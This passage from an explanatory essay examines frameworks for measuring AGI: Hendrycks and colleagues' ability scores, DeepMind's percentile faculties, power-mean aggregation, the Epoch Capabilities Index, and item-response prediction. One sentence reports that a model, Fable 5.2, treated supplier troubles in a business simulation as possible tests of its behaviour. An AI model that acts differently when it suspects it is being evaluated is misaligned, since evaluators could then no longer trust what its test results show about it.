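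The last point GPT-5 lost was for adaptation. The example test is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards that differ in colour, shape and number, and are told only whether each choice is right. After a while the rule changes without warning. Astra would probably earn this point, because it had to learn the controls and goals of the ARC-AGI-3 games from the effects of its actions, which seems harder, but nobody has yet given it the card test.

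A model's training data might also contain the answers to well-known psychological tests. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that evaluators rephrase the questions or replace them with similar ones, much as in a perturbation test.

### Why both models scored zero on memory storage

The storage tasks test whether a system remembers information from earlier days. A user might ask for the name of somebody they met yesterday, the main conflict in a film from last weekend, or a balance sheet in the format they discussed this week. A model can't answer such requests if its parameters stay fixed after training and each session starts with an empty context. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this limitation to amnesia, because the model has to relearn the same background in every interaction.

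Developers can work around the problem by putting weeks of documents into a long context, or by having software search a database and add the results to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions", in which a strength in one area hides a weakness in another. They argue that long contexts are expensive and can't handle tasks that build on weeks of experience. They suggest that a real solution might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters as the model gains experience.

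This makes it hard to grade a chatbot that saves notes about each conversation and reads them at the start of the next. One example task is reminding the user of a grocery list, and saved notes would be enough for that. If the notes count, changing the harness could raise the score without changing the model. If they don't, the score depends on how a system remembers as well as what it remembers, and two systems that give identical answers could get different scores. The claimant has to choose a reading before the test.

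The choice has a limited effect on the total. A system with no storage and full marks elsewhere would still score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues use this example when they advise reporting the whole profile alongside the total.

### How much the scores depend on the grader

Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks but don't tie them to a fixed dataset. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. When their definition mentions a dataset, success on it is usually necessary but not sufficient for credit.

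This makes sense because contamination can spoil any fixed set of questions, but a task description such as "remember a procedure for a week" stays useful after a particular set of procedures has leaked.

The disadvantage is that two people can grade the same model with different questions and different standards. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, and expect readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable. The scores they published are their own estimates. Aguilera Briones rated psychometric definitions "high" on whether competent people could build a test and agree on its outcome. That seems generous, since Hendrycks and colleagues use a psychometric definition and expect estimates to differ.

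The ten abilities divide into 47 subtests, each scored in whole points. Seventeen subtests are worth one point, so a grader who thinks a model deserves half credit must give it zero or one. If one grader gives a point more than another on ten subtests and they agree on the rest, their totals differ by ten points, a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Two graders could score the same answers, without knowing which model wrote them, to measure how much they disagree.

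Graders also have no human scores to compare with. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything tested, which is a higher standard than having a college degree. One algebra example involves three whole numbers in increasing order, *a*, 720 and *b*, each the same multiple of the one before. The solver has to find the smallest possible *b* and add up its digits. The smallest *b* is 768, so the answer is 21, but many well-educated adults would not find it. A system could therefore score below 100% and still match many of the people the definition describes.

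### Google DeepMind's framework

The lack of a robust human comparison is one of the faults that Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, find in earlier proposals, including the one by Hendrycks and his co-authors. Their team at Google DeepMind included Shane Legg and Meredith Ringel Morris, who had worked on the "Levels of AGI" grid. They drew on brain imaging, studies of patients and laboratory experiments as well as psychological tests, and arrived at ten faculties:

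- **Perception:** extracting and processing information from the senses.
- **Generation:** producing speech, text, movements and computer actions.
- **Attention:** focusing on what matters.
- **Learning:** acquiring new knowledge and skills.
- **Memory:** storing and retrieving information over time.
- **Reasoning:** drawing valid conclusions.
- **Metacognition:** monitoring and controlling one's own thinking.
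- **Executive functions:** planning, resisting impulses and switching between ideas.
- **Problem solving:** finding solutions in particular domains.
- **Social cognition:** interpreting social situations and responding suitably.

Problem solving and social cognition are composite faculties, which require several of the other eight at once. Including them partly addresses the objection that a system might pass every separate test but fail when it has to combine its abilities.

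The protocol has three stages. First, evaluators give the system many tasks for each faculty, varied in format and difficulty. The tasks should be private, so that developers can't train on them, and an independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results. Second, evaluators give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary education (high school in the United States). Third, they calculate the percentage of those adults the system outperforms on each faculty.

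Burnell and colleagues say their list concerns what a system can accomplish, not how it does so. They apply this consistently to memory, where they want to know how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever mechanism it uses, so a chatbot's saved notes could count. But they also write that automatic pattern matching would not typically count as reasoning, which is a condition on the process. A system that outperformed 90% of people on the reasoning tasks by matching patterns would get a high reasoning score even though, under their definition, it had not reasoned. To prevent this, the tasks would have to include problems that pattern matching can't solve.

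They also leave open whether to combine task scores within a faculty using a simple average or an item response model, so evaluators would need to choose one in advance.

### What a percentile profile means

Burnell and colleagues illustrate the profiles with three hypothetical systems. The first falls below the human median on some faculties, which they regard as a significant cognitive weakness. The second beats the median on all ten, and they expect it to do well in many real situations. The third outperforms everyone in the sample on every faculty. They also discuss a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty, but say even that result would need further scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions from it.

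Few people would meet the standard of beating the median on all ten faculties. If human scores on the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would meet it (0.5¹⁰). The scores probably correlate, though. If they follow a normal distribution and every pair correlates at 0.5, the share is one in 11, or about 9%. The other 91% would have at least one "significant cognitive weakness" by the same standard.

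One score below the median is therefore poor evidence that a system lacks human generality. A system at the 45th percentile for attention has the kind of weakness most people have, but one that outperforms nobody at learning has a weakness most people don't. Burnell and colleagues write that lagging behind humans in any faculty would clearly demonstrate a failure to match human generality, but they would need to specify how far behind.

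Placing a system at the top of the scale also requires a large sample of people. Suppose a system's true place is the 97th percentile, and evaluators compare it with 100 people. The system has about a 19% chance of outperforming at least 99 of them, which would put it at the 99th percentile by luck. Burnell and colleagues ask evaluators to report this uncertainty, along with uncertainty from poor tasks and from a model's varying answers to the same question.

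### The Kaggle competition

Most of the tests for such a profile did not exist in March 2026, so Google launched a competition to design them on Kaggle, its platform for data science contests. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced the competition along with the framework. Entrants had a month to design tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The prizes totaled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries in every track and $25,000 for each of the four best overall.

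One of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a metacognition test by two researchers at Eros GenAI. According to Eros Innovation's *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), the test measures whether a model judges its own confidence accurately and whether it declines to answer when unsure. The researchers ran it on eight models, with questions about mathematics, logic and facts.

*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, describes how a bet can reveal whether a model's confidence affects its decisions. Suppose a right answer wins 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and declining to answer scores 0. If the probability of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* − 4(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only if *p* is above 0.8. If a model gives its confidence as 60% and answers anyway, either its stated confidence isn't guiding its choice or the choice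 isn't aimed at maximising its score.

zxsimon and a partner won a track prize for Turn Bench, a test of executive functions that consists of simple games. In one, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that will produce them automatically, and the goal changes partway through. In another, the player fights with a team of three creatures whose strengths are hidden and may reverse during the game. There are eight variants with 100 scenarios each.

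Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time, wrote that this had been "a critical mistake", and kept building. A test only of whether it could identify the mistake would have missed its failure to change its plan.

Turn Bench doesn't yet meet the framework's standard for human comparison. Five people tried the creature battles and found them trivial. Even if 45% of adults would fail, five randomly chosen adults would all succeed 5% of the time (0.55⁵), so a sample of five can't establish what most adults can do. The games are also public, so a private test would need new ones. zxsimon acknowledges that the test doesn't closely resemble real work or show that its results are stable when the prompts change.

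An opinion piece, nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, relays accusations from the forum Hacker News that an AI had written another winner, one of the grand prize entries. The accusations are weak evidence about the test itself, because an AI could write a good test. Checking the questions and having people answer them would give better evidence.

The competition covered five of the ten faculties and rewarded people for designing tests, so even excellent entries couldn't supply a complete profile. Google has since announced another test and competition. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, 2026) describes 544 prompts that test the reliability of LLMs, a narrower aim than profiling a system across ten faculties.

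### The frameworks compared

| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Separate scores for mathematics, literacy and speed; social skills spread across several abilities; no physical skills | Separate scores for attention, metacognition and social cognition; speed measured alongside the profile; movement included under generation |
| Human baseline | A description of a well-educated adult, without measured scores | Scores from a representative sample of adults with upper secondary education |
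| Tools | Search and long contexts may hide a weakness | Test the whole system with its built-in tools, and give people the same ones |
| Graders | Anyone; the published scores are the authors' own | Evaluators whose tasks and results a third party audits |
| Systems scored in the paper | GPT-4 and GPT-5 | Three hypothetical systems |

If a test of historical knowledge lets the system search the internet, it measures searching, as Burnell and colleagues recognise. Giving people a search engine too makes the comparison fair, but the test still doesn't measure memory. Banning tools, however, may produce a score for a system that nobody uses. Evaluators could run the test both ways and publish both results, as ARC Prize did with its two harnesses.

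Under the 2025 definition, one clear failure, such as forgetting a procedure overnight, would in principle refute the claim that a system is AGI, because a score of 100% requires success at every task. In practice, a defender can dispute the grader's questions or standard unless both sides have agreed on them beforehand. A claim about a particular total, such as "this model scores at least 80%", is more open to such disputes because small differences in judgement add up across the 47 subtests.

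Google DeepMind's framework has no percentile at which a system becomes AGI, so the claimant has to choose one. A claimant might say, for example, that Model M reaches the human median on every faculty. With a sample of 1,000 adults, a percentile near the median has a standard error of √(0.25/1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. Allowing also for variation in the tasks and in the model's answers, the claimant could agree that the claim is refuted if the model outperforms 46% of the sample or fewer on any faculty. A somewhat lower cut-off would be safer, because testing ten faculties gives ten chances of an unlucky result.

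Testing that claim requires all ten sets of tasks, but a narrower claim could be tested now. For example, to test whether Model M remembers a newly taught procedure better than the median adult, researchers need only a private set of procedures, a one-week delay, the same rules about notes for the model and the adults, and enough adult participants.

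## Combining dimensions into one score and tracking it over time

Ten separate scores show which of two systems is more general only if one system scores at least as high as the other on every ability. Otherwise, someone has to decide how much a strength in one ability can offset a weakness in another. That decision can determine which system ranks higher and how close AI seems to human generality.

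### Compensability

Compensability is how far a high score on one dimension can make up for a low score on another. For example, one system might score 50% on each of two abilities, while another scores 90% and 10%.

| Rule of combination | Scores of 50% and 50% | Scores of 90% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (add, then divide by two) | 50% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (multiply, then take the square root) | 50% | 30% |
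| Harmonic mean (average the reciprocals, then invert) | 50% | 18% |
| Lowest score | 50% | 10% |

Under the arithmetic mean, the 90% fully makes up for the 10%. Under the last rule it doesn't help at all.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the arithmetic mean that Hendrycks and his co-authors use for their AGI score, and replaces it with a family of averages called power means. For *n* scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the formula is:

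AGIₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

The exponent *p* sets the compensability, or how much a high score can make up for a low one. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when *p* is 1 and the harmonic mean when *p* is −1. It is undefined at *p* = 0, so Fourati uses the geometric mean there, which is the formula's limit as *p* approaches zero. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. To avoid relying on one value of *p*, Fourati averages the results over every *p* from −1 to 1 by plotting them against *p* and dividing the area under the curve by the width of that range.

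Fourati applied this to the first version of the scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5, in which GPT-5's total was 58%. In a later version, it was 57%.

| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 1 (arithmetic) | 27% | 58% |
| *p* = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| *p* = 0 (geometric) | 0% | 16% |
| *p* = −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| *p* = −1 (harmonic) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over all *p* from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5 is either more than halfway to AGI or less than a quarter of the way, on the same answers to the same questions.

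Fourati argues for the stricter scores because abilities depend on each other. Reasoning needs working memory and learning needs long-term storage, so one serious weakness can limit the whole system. This is true of only some work. A system that forgets everything overnight can't run a six-month project, but it can still prove a theorem in an afternoon. The right amount of compensability therefore depends on what the claimant says the system can do, and using a range of −1 to 1 is as much a choice as using a single value.

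Fourati also cites the fact that people who do well at one ability tend to do well at others, and infers that the abilities reinforce each other. This doesn't follow, because good schooling or good health could improve several abilities at once without any of them helping the others.

The averaging rule affects only the size of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no power mean can put GPT-4 ahead. When each model leads on some abilities, the rule can also change their order. Fourati lists the results of several models on 17 benchmarks, from competition mathematics to common sense in 100 languages, and two of the models switch order under a different type of average.

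| Average of the 17 scores | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 58.2% | 56.5% |
| Geometric | 39.7% | 42.3% |
| Harmonic | 10.8% | 16.8% |

GPT-5.1 loses its lead in the geometric mean because of one benchmark, ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests how well a model understands a computer screen. GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% on it and Claude scored 36.2%. The harmonic mean is even more sensitive to low scores. On a set of very hard contest problems, GPT-5.1 scored 1.0% and Claude 1.6%. If GPT-5.1 had also scored 1.6% on that one benchmark out of 17, its harmonic mean would have been 14.2% instead of 10.8%.

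### The floor that replaces a zero

A geometric mean multiplies the scores, so a single zero makes the result zero. With a negative *p*, a zero score would require dividing by zero. Fourati avoids both problems by replacing any score below 0.000001 with that number, which the paper describes as a minimal detectable competence or a noise floor. GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage, so its geometric mean depends heavily on the number that replaces that zero.

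The later published scores, written as fractions, are 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. The nine scores above zero multiply to about 0.00726. If *f* is the floor, the geometric mean is:

(0.00726 × *f*)^(1/10) = 0.00726^(1/10) × *f*^(1/10) ≈ 0.611 × *f*^(1/10)

| Floor *f* | *f*^(1/10) | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.251 | 15% |
| 0.001 | 0.501 | 31% |
| 0.01 | 0.631 | 39% |
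| 0.05 | 0.741 | 45% |

GPT-5's answers are the same in every row. Its zero could mean it succeeds at 1% of the storage tasks, or 5%, and nobody measured whether it succeeds once in a million attempts. The ratio between the models' geometric means is even less stable because GPT-4 has four zeros. GPT-5's mean is about 66 times GPT-4's with the smallest floor and about four times GPT-4's with a floor of 0.01.

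With a fixed floor, the geometric mean also depends on the scale of the scores. The paper's formula uses scores from 0 to 100, and on that scale a floor of 0.000001 would give GPT-5 a geometric mean of about 10%. The published 16% matches a scale from 0 to 1.

Averaging over *p* reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With the later scores, GPT-5's average over all *p* is about 23% with the smallest floor and 36% with a floor of 0.01. The previous section's example of a system with a total of 90%, which has no long-term storage but full marks elsewhere, would average about 38% with the smallest floor and 56% with a floor of 0.01. A reader might reasonably want such a system to score below 90%, but the difference between 38% and 56% comes entirely from the choice of floor.

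The floor also affects two more of Fourati's conclusions. Fourati simulates a future model by raising GPT-5's storage score from 0 to 30%, and finds that a modest improvement in the weakest ability can produce a disproportionate gain. With the later scores, this change would raise the geometric mean from 15% to 54%. But about 60% of that gain would come from raising the storage score from one in a million to one in a hundred, a difference too small for the original scoring to detect.

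Fourati also calls 24% an upper bound on GPT-5's general competence, because using geometric instead of arithmetic means within each ability lowers the ten ability scores too. For example, GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70% to about 5% if its five subtests count equally, because GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation. With a floor of 0.01, the reasoning score would be 35%.

Fourati cites results on other benchmarks as support. GPT-5 scored about 18% on ARC-AGI-2 in its Pro version and 10% in another setting, both closer to its 24% than to 58%. GPT-4 scored roughly 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, which is close to its 7%. This support is weak because the comparison uses a different benchmark for each model, and a percentage on one test has no fixed relation to a percentage on another. GPT-5.1's scores on the 17 benchmarks ranged from 1% to 94%, so almost any overall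 score would be close to one of them.

The simplest way to avoid depending on the floor is to keep *p* well above zero. At *p* = 0.5, GPT-5 scores 49% with a floor of 0.000001 and 50% with a floor of 0.01, and the rule still lowers the score of an uneven profile. A claimant who thinks every ability is essential could instead set a minimum for each one and report which abilities miss it.

### What correlated scores show

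Another way to get one number is to apply factor analysis to the scores of many models, as psychologists do with people's scores. If one common factor accounts for most of the correlations between tests, each model's estimated position on that factor can serve as its score. The weights are calculated from the data instead of chosen by hand, and tests that correlate more strongly with the factor count for more.

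David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, who have studied correlations between LLMs' test scores, ask whether such a factor reflects general ability or achievement. Achievement is what a system has learned from its training. General ability would also help it with problems its training didn't cover. Both can produce the same correlations. Students who spent more years at school usually know more history and more algebra, though knowing the dates of a war doesn't help them solve an equation. Similarly, a developer that doubles its spending on training may buy more material in every subject, and the scores will rise together.

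The correlations also depend on which models are in the sample. Suppose four models have these invented scores.

| Model | Mathematics | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, first | 30 | 40 |
| 2024, second | 40 | 30 |
| 2026, first | 80 | 90 |
| 2026, second | 90 | 80 |

The correlation between mathematics and writing is 0.92 across all four models, but within either year, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at writing. The common factor suggested by the high correlation therefore mostly reflects that the later models are better. It is useful for tracking progress but doesn't explain why the models improved.

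To separate ability from achievement, researchers would need to compare models with similar training budgets, or test all the models on material none of them trained on. If a common factor still accounted for the scores on unfamiliar material, that would favour general ability. If those scores were unrelated to the factor, achievement would be the better explanation.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

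The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) reduces many benchmarks to one number per model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says that the first version used nearly 40 of them. The method resembles item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of exam questions. It gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which are related by a logistic curve:

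Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, a model rated 140 should score 50%, one rated 150 should score 88%, and one rated 160 should score 98%. Going from 160 to 170 would add less than two percentage points, so this benchmark can no longer separate the best models, and harder ones are needed. Each model needs to be tested on only some of the benchmarks, so Epoch can compare two models that were never tested on the same one, as long as other models' results link the benchmarks they were tested on.

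Epoch AI estimates all these values together from all the available scores, and rates a model only if it has results on at least four benchmarks. Epoch chose the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150, and there is no maximum. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and in theory a gain of ten points is equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

| Model | Release | ECI |
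|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 122 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 159 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Late 2026 | 173.4 |

The values come from different editions of the index. The figure for GPT-4 is from Globaia, a website that displays Epoch's data, while Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8. GPT-4 hasn't changed, so the difference of almost four points shows how much the estimates can move when Epoch adds models and benchmarks. Anyone making a claim about the trend should therefore take its first and last scores from the same edition.

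The newest value comes from *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, a review of the model by the blogger thezvi, which puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon second at 169.8. That lead may be smaller than the uncertainty. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Gemini 3 Pro was almost seven points wide, from 151.5 to 158.4.

The rise since GPT-4 is far too large for such errors to explain. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while the best non-reasoning models have gained 6 points a year.

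### Why the index can rise without more generality

The index is compensatory, like an arithmetic mean, so strong results on some benchmarks can offset weaker results on others. Epoch AI explains that a model can score 155 overall if it performs as well as expected of a 160 model on mathematics benchmarks but less well on the rest. The index would therefore rise even if developers improved their models only in mathematics and programming.

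Two models Anthropic released in 2026 show how one number can hide this kind of difference. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Epoch rated Opus 5 at 159 and Fable 5 at 161 overall, but gave both 161 for software engineering. Opus 5 therefore trailed only on the other benchmarks.

A record score can also coincide with a decline in some areas. When Fable 5.2 took first place on the index, it scored 64% on PhysicianBench, a medical benchmark, while the best earlier Claude model had scored 68%. thezvi notes that Anthropic attributed the drop to noise, which may be right. The same review reports that Fable 5.2 did poorly on Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending business. Fable 5.2 treated its suppliers' troubles as possible tests of its behaviour, paid more for its stock and had difficulty with memory.

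Abilities that no benchmark covers can't affect the index. The trend might miss, for example, whether AI systems get better at a difficult task by attempting it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced EBR-bench, which tests this ability with a complex board game. Early results suggested that AI systems struggle to improve this way.

Epoch AI publishes indices for separate domains, but they aren't designed to show whether a domain lags behind. The method puts every domain on the same level as the general index, so a score for mathematics shows how a model compares with other models. If all models were poor at some ability by human standards, the index for that ability could still be as high as the others.

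*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a LessWrong post, deals with this by adding human baselines and replacing the single capability with four. On scientific knowledge and reasoning, the best models have passed every group of people in the comparison. On agentic tasks, where a model works by itself, they were only reaching the level of a skilled generalist in summer 2026. On "fluid intelligence" (the post's term), they had probably passed average people but not experts. The fourth axis covers older question-answering benchmarks.

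The split supports the suspicion that a single score hides uneven progress. Where each ability stands is less certain, because four of the ten runs of the analysis reached a different solution that placed the human groups somewhat differently. Another caveat, according to the post, is that the scientific result arguably reflects breadth of recall more than the ability to do science.

A highly specialised model may score low on the index even if it is excellent in its own field, so a high score requires reasonable results on a variety of benchmarks. The rise from 122 to about 173 is good evidence that the best models have improved at much of what the benchmarks test. We would need a separate measurement to show that their abilities have become more even, or that they can now do kinds of work outside the benchmarks.

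### Three testable versions of "becoming more general"

"AI is becoming more general" can mean at least three things, and different evidence would falsify each. It can mean that the weakest ability improves, that the spread between abilities narrows, or that gains extend to tasks nobody trained the models for. The published profiles of GPT-4 and GPT-5 are enough to test the first two.

| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
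|---|---|---|
| Lowest ability score | 0% | 0% |
| Number of zeros | 4 | 1 |
| Gap between highest and lowest | 80 points | 100 points |
| Standard deviation of the ten scores | 26.9 points | 31.3 points |
| Standard deviation divided by the mean | 0.99 | 0.55 |

The claim that the weakest ability improved is false on these scores, because both models scored zero for memory storage. If a grader gave GPT-5 one point for recalling a saved note, its lowest score would rise to 10% and the claim would be true. Scoring in whole points could also hide an improvement from 1% to 8%. Counting zeros instead would show clear progress, because GPT-4 scored zero for reasoning, vision and hearing and GPT-5 did not. Both measures are reasonable, but the claimant has to name one before seeing the scores.

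The standard deviation of the ability scores, √(Σ(*s* − mean)²/10), rose by about four points, because GPT-5 reached 100% in two abilities while storage stayed at zero. By that measure, the claim that the spread narrowed is false. Divided by the mean, the standard deviation fell by almost half. But this ratio would also fall if every score rose by ten points, because the mean would go up while the gaps between abilities stayed the same.

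The plain standard deviation has the opposite problem. A system that scored zero on everything would have a standard deviation of zero, and a system could lower its standard deviation by getting worse at what it does best. A sensible version of the claim would therefore require the standard deviation to fall without any ability getting worse. GPT-5 doesn't meet this requirement. It scores higher than GPT-4 on seven of the ten abilities and the same on the other three, but its standard deviation is also higher.

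The third version requires tasks that the developers didn't train for, and the two profiles don't identify such tasks. Anthropic has made this kind of claim about Fable 5.2, saying that it is much better than earlier Claude models at controlling physical robots, even on tasks it was never explicitly trained for. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

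An improvement of 37 points is substantial, and robot control is very different from writing text. But RoboDojo is public, so a developer could have trained on similar tasks, and "explicit" does not rule out training on related material such as robot software or descriptions of movements. As with the tests of reasoning, outsiders can avoid this problem by writing new tasks after the developer has finished both models.

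For example, independent testers could devise 20 unfamiliar kinds of task and give them to both models with the same harness. The developer might claim that the newer model gains at least five points on 80% of such kinds, and agree that the claim is refuted if the model gains that much on ten or fewer of the 20. If the claim were true and the kinds were a random sample, a result that bad would occur in about 0.3% of tests. The testers would need enough questions of each kind to measure a five-point gain reliably. They should also choose the kinds without looking at either model's results, because it is easy to find 20 on which a new model happens to have improved.

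## Whether the dimensions predict results on new tasks

People who read that a model is good at deduction will expect it to do well on deduction problems it hasn't been given before. If a list of abilities can't support such expectations, it only categorizes past results.

Construct validity is how well a test measures what its designers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of LLM benchmarks, describes several ways psychologists check it. A test of deduction, for example, should cover the main kinds of deduction. Its scores should correlate strongly with scores on other deduction tests (convergent validity) and less strongly with scores on tests of something else, such as vocabulary (discriminant validity). Its scores should also predict how the test-taker does on other tasks (predictive validity).

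Prediction is the hardest of these checks to pass by accident. Someone who already has all the results can nearly always find a set of abilities that accounts for them, but can't do this with results on tasks that weren't used to choose the abilities. The abilities should also predict those results better than a simple average score does, because an average requires no list of abilities.

A model's average score on a test is a poor predictor of whether it will answer a particular question correctly. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on the AIME mathematics competition. For someone who knows only that figure, the best estimate of the model's chance of success is 79.8% for every AIME problem, from the easiest to the hardest.

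### Item response theory

Item response theory, the statistical method behind many exams, gives a separate prediction for each question. A common version uses the curve that Epoch AI fits to whole benchmarks, so the probability of a correct answer is:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty on the same scale, and *a* is a slope that measures how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Suppose a model has an ability of 2 and each question has a slope of 1. On a question with a difficulty of 1, the model's chance of answering correctly is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. Its chance falls to 50% at a difficulty of 2 and about 27% at a difficulty of 3.

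Jo and Wilson argue in their position paper that evaluators should state which theory of capability they are using. Even averaging scores relies on a theory, in which mistakes are random and every question is equally informative. Jo and Wilson don't think any one theory is always best. They propose an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators record and justify their assumptions. If a claim is meant to be refutable, the claimant would have to fill in the card before the test.

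Item response theory can't normally predict success on a new question. Testers estimate a question's discrimination (*a*) and difficulty (*b*) from the answers of many models, so they don't know either value until models have attempted the question. The estimates can also change when testers add models to the pool. To predict results on a new task, testers need a way to estimate difficulty from the question itself.

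### Rating questions by what they demand

Zhou and colleagues do this with 18 rating scales. Their study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, a year after the preprint. The preprint gives a simplified example in which a system's four abilities are at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system should fail because its second ability is two levels too low.

Eleven of the scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal expression and modelling other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover features that can make a question harder without requiring more ability. Atypicality, included to allow for contamination, is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in places such as textbooks or the web. Volume is how long the question takes. Putting ten easy sums into one question and requiring all ten answers to be right raises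 its volume but not its demand for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on each scale, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above. Five people rated a sample of the questions and discussed their disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where values over 0.7 usually count as good. All five people were study authors, so it is less clear how consistently outsiders would apply the scales.

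As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(*l*−1) should be able to answer a question at level *l*, or one in ten at level 2 and one in 1,000 at level 4. One of the study's own examples doesn't fit. In the Sally–Anne test, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the solver has to say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest this might be level 4 for modelling other minds, but most five-year-olds can solve it.

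The example is only an illustration, but it casts doubt on whether level 4 means the same thing on every scale. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tries to improve the levels by basing them on how often people answer questions correctly, and uses an LLM to help adjust the figures to represent the world's population.

### From ratings to an ability profile

To estimate a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues select the questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other. They calculate the model's success rate at each level and fit a curve like the one in item response theory. The ability is roughly the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 on the scale for knowledge of natural science, estimated from 3,785 questions.

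The model answered 62% of those questions correctly. If testers repeated each level-5 question 500 times, the model's average score would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level and its ability would stay the same. Adding other models to the study wouldn't change its ability either.

Abilities above 5 are extrapolations, because the questions stop at that level. To fit the curves, Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point at level 20, where success is zero, and give it half the total weight. This should hardly affect a steep curve, but it could greatly affect the curve of a strong model whose success rate barely falls between levels 1 and 5.

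The profiles help explain how people can test one model's reasoning and reach opposite conclusions. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a fairly small reasoning model, had abilities of 4.5 for quantitative reasoning, 4.3 for logical reasoning and 4.2 for inductive reasoning. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, where a typical question demands levels of 2, 1 and 0 respectively. It scored 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, a benchmark of olympiad-style mathematics, where the demands are around 4 and sometimes 5.

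A model whose abilities are all above 4 can still score that low because a question can make several demands at once. If a question made three demands, each exactly at the model's limit, and the model met each one independently half the time, it would answer 12.5% of such questions correctly (0.5³).

### How well the ratings predict success

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of 15 LLMs. Each predictor takes a question's 19 ratings and estimates the probability that the model will answer correctly. They compared these predictors with two other kinds that use the question's text. One uses a numerical summary of the words, and the other is an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama that they trained to predict success.

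The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question that the model gets right than to a randomly chosen question that it gets wrong. Perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The calibration error in the table is the typical gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual success rates.

| Questions to predict | AUROC with the ratings | Calibration error with the ratings | AUROC of the rivals |
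|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 | About the same for the trained Llama |
| Tasks left out of the training | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.79 for the trained Llama, 0.74 for the word summary |
| Whole benchmarks left out | 0.75 | 0.04 | Both fell much further |

These figures are averages over the 15 models that give more weight to the more accurate ones, and small models were harder to predict.

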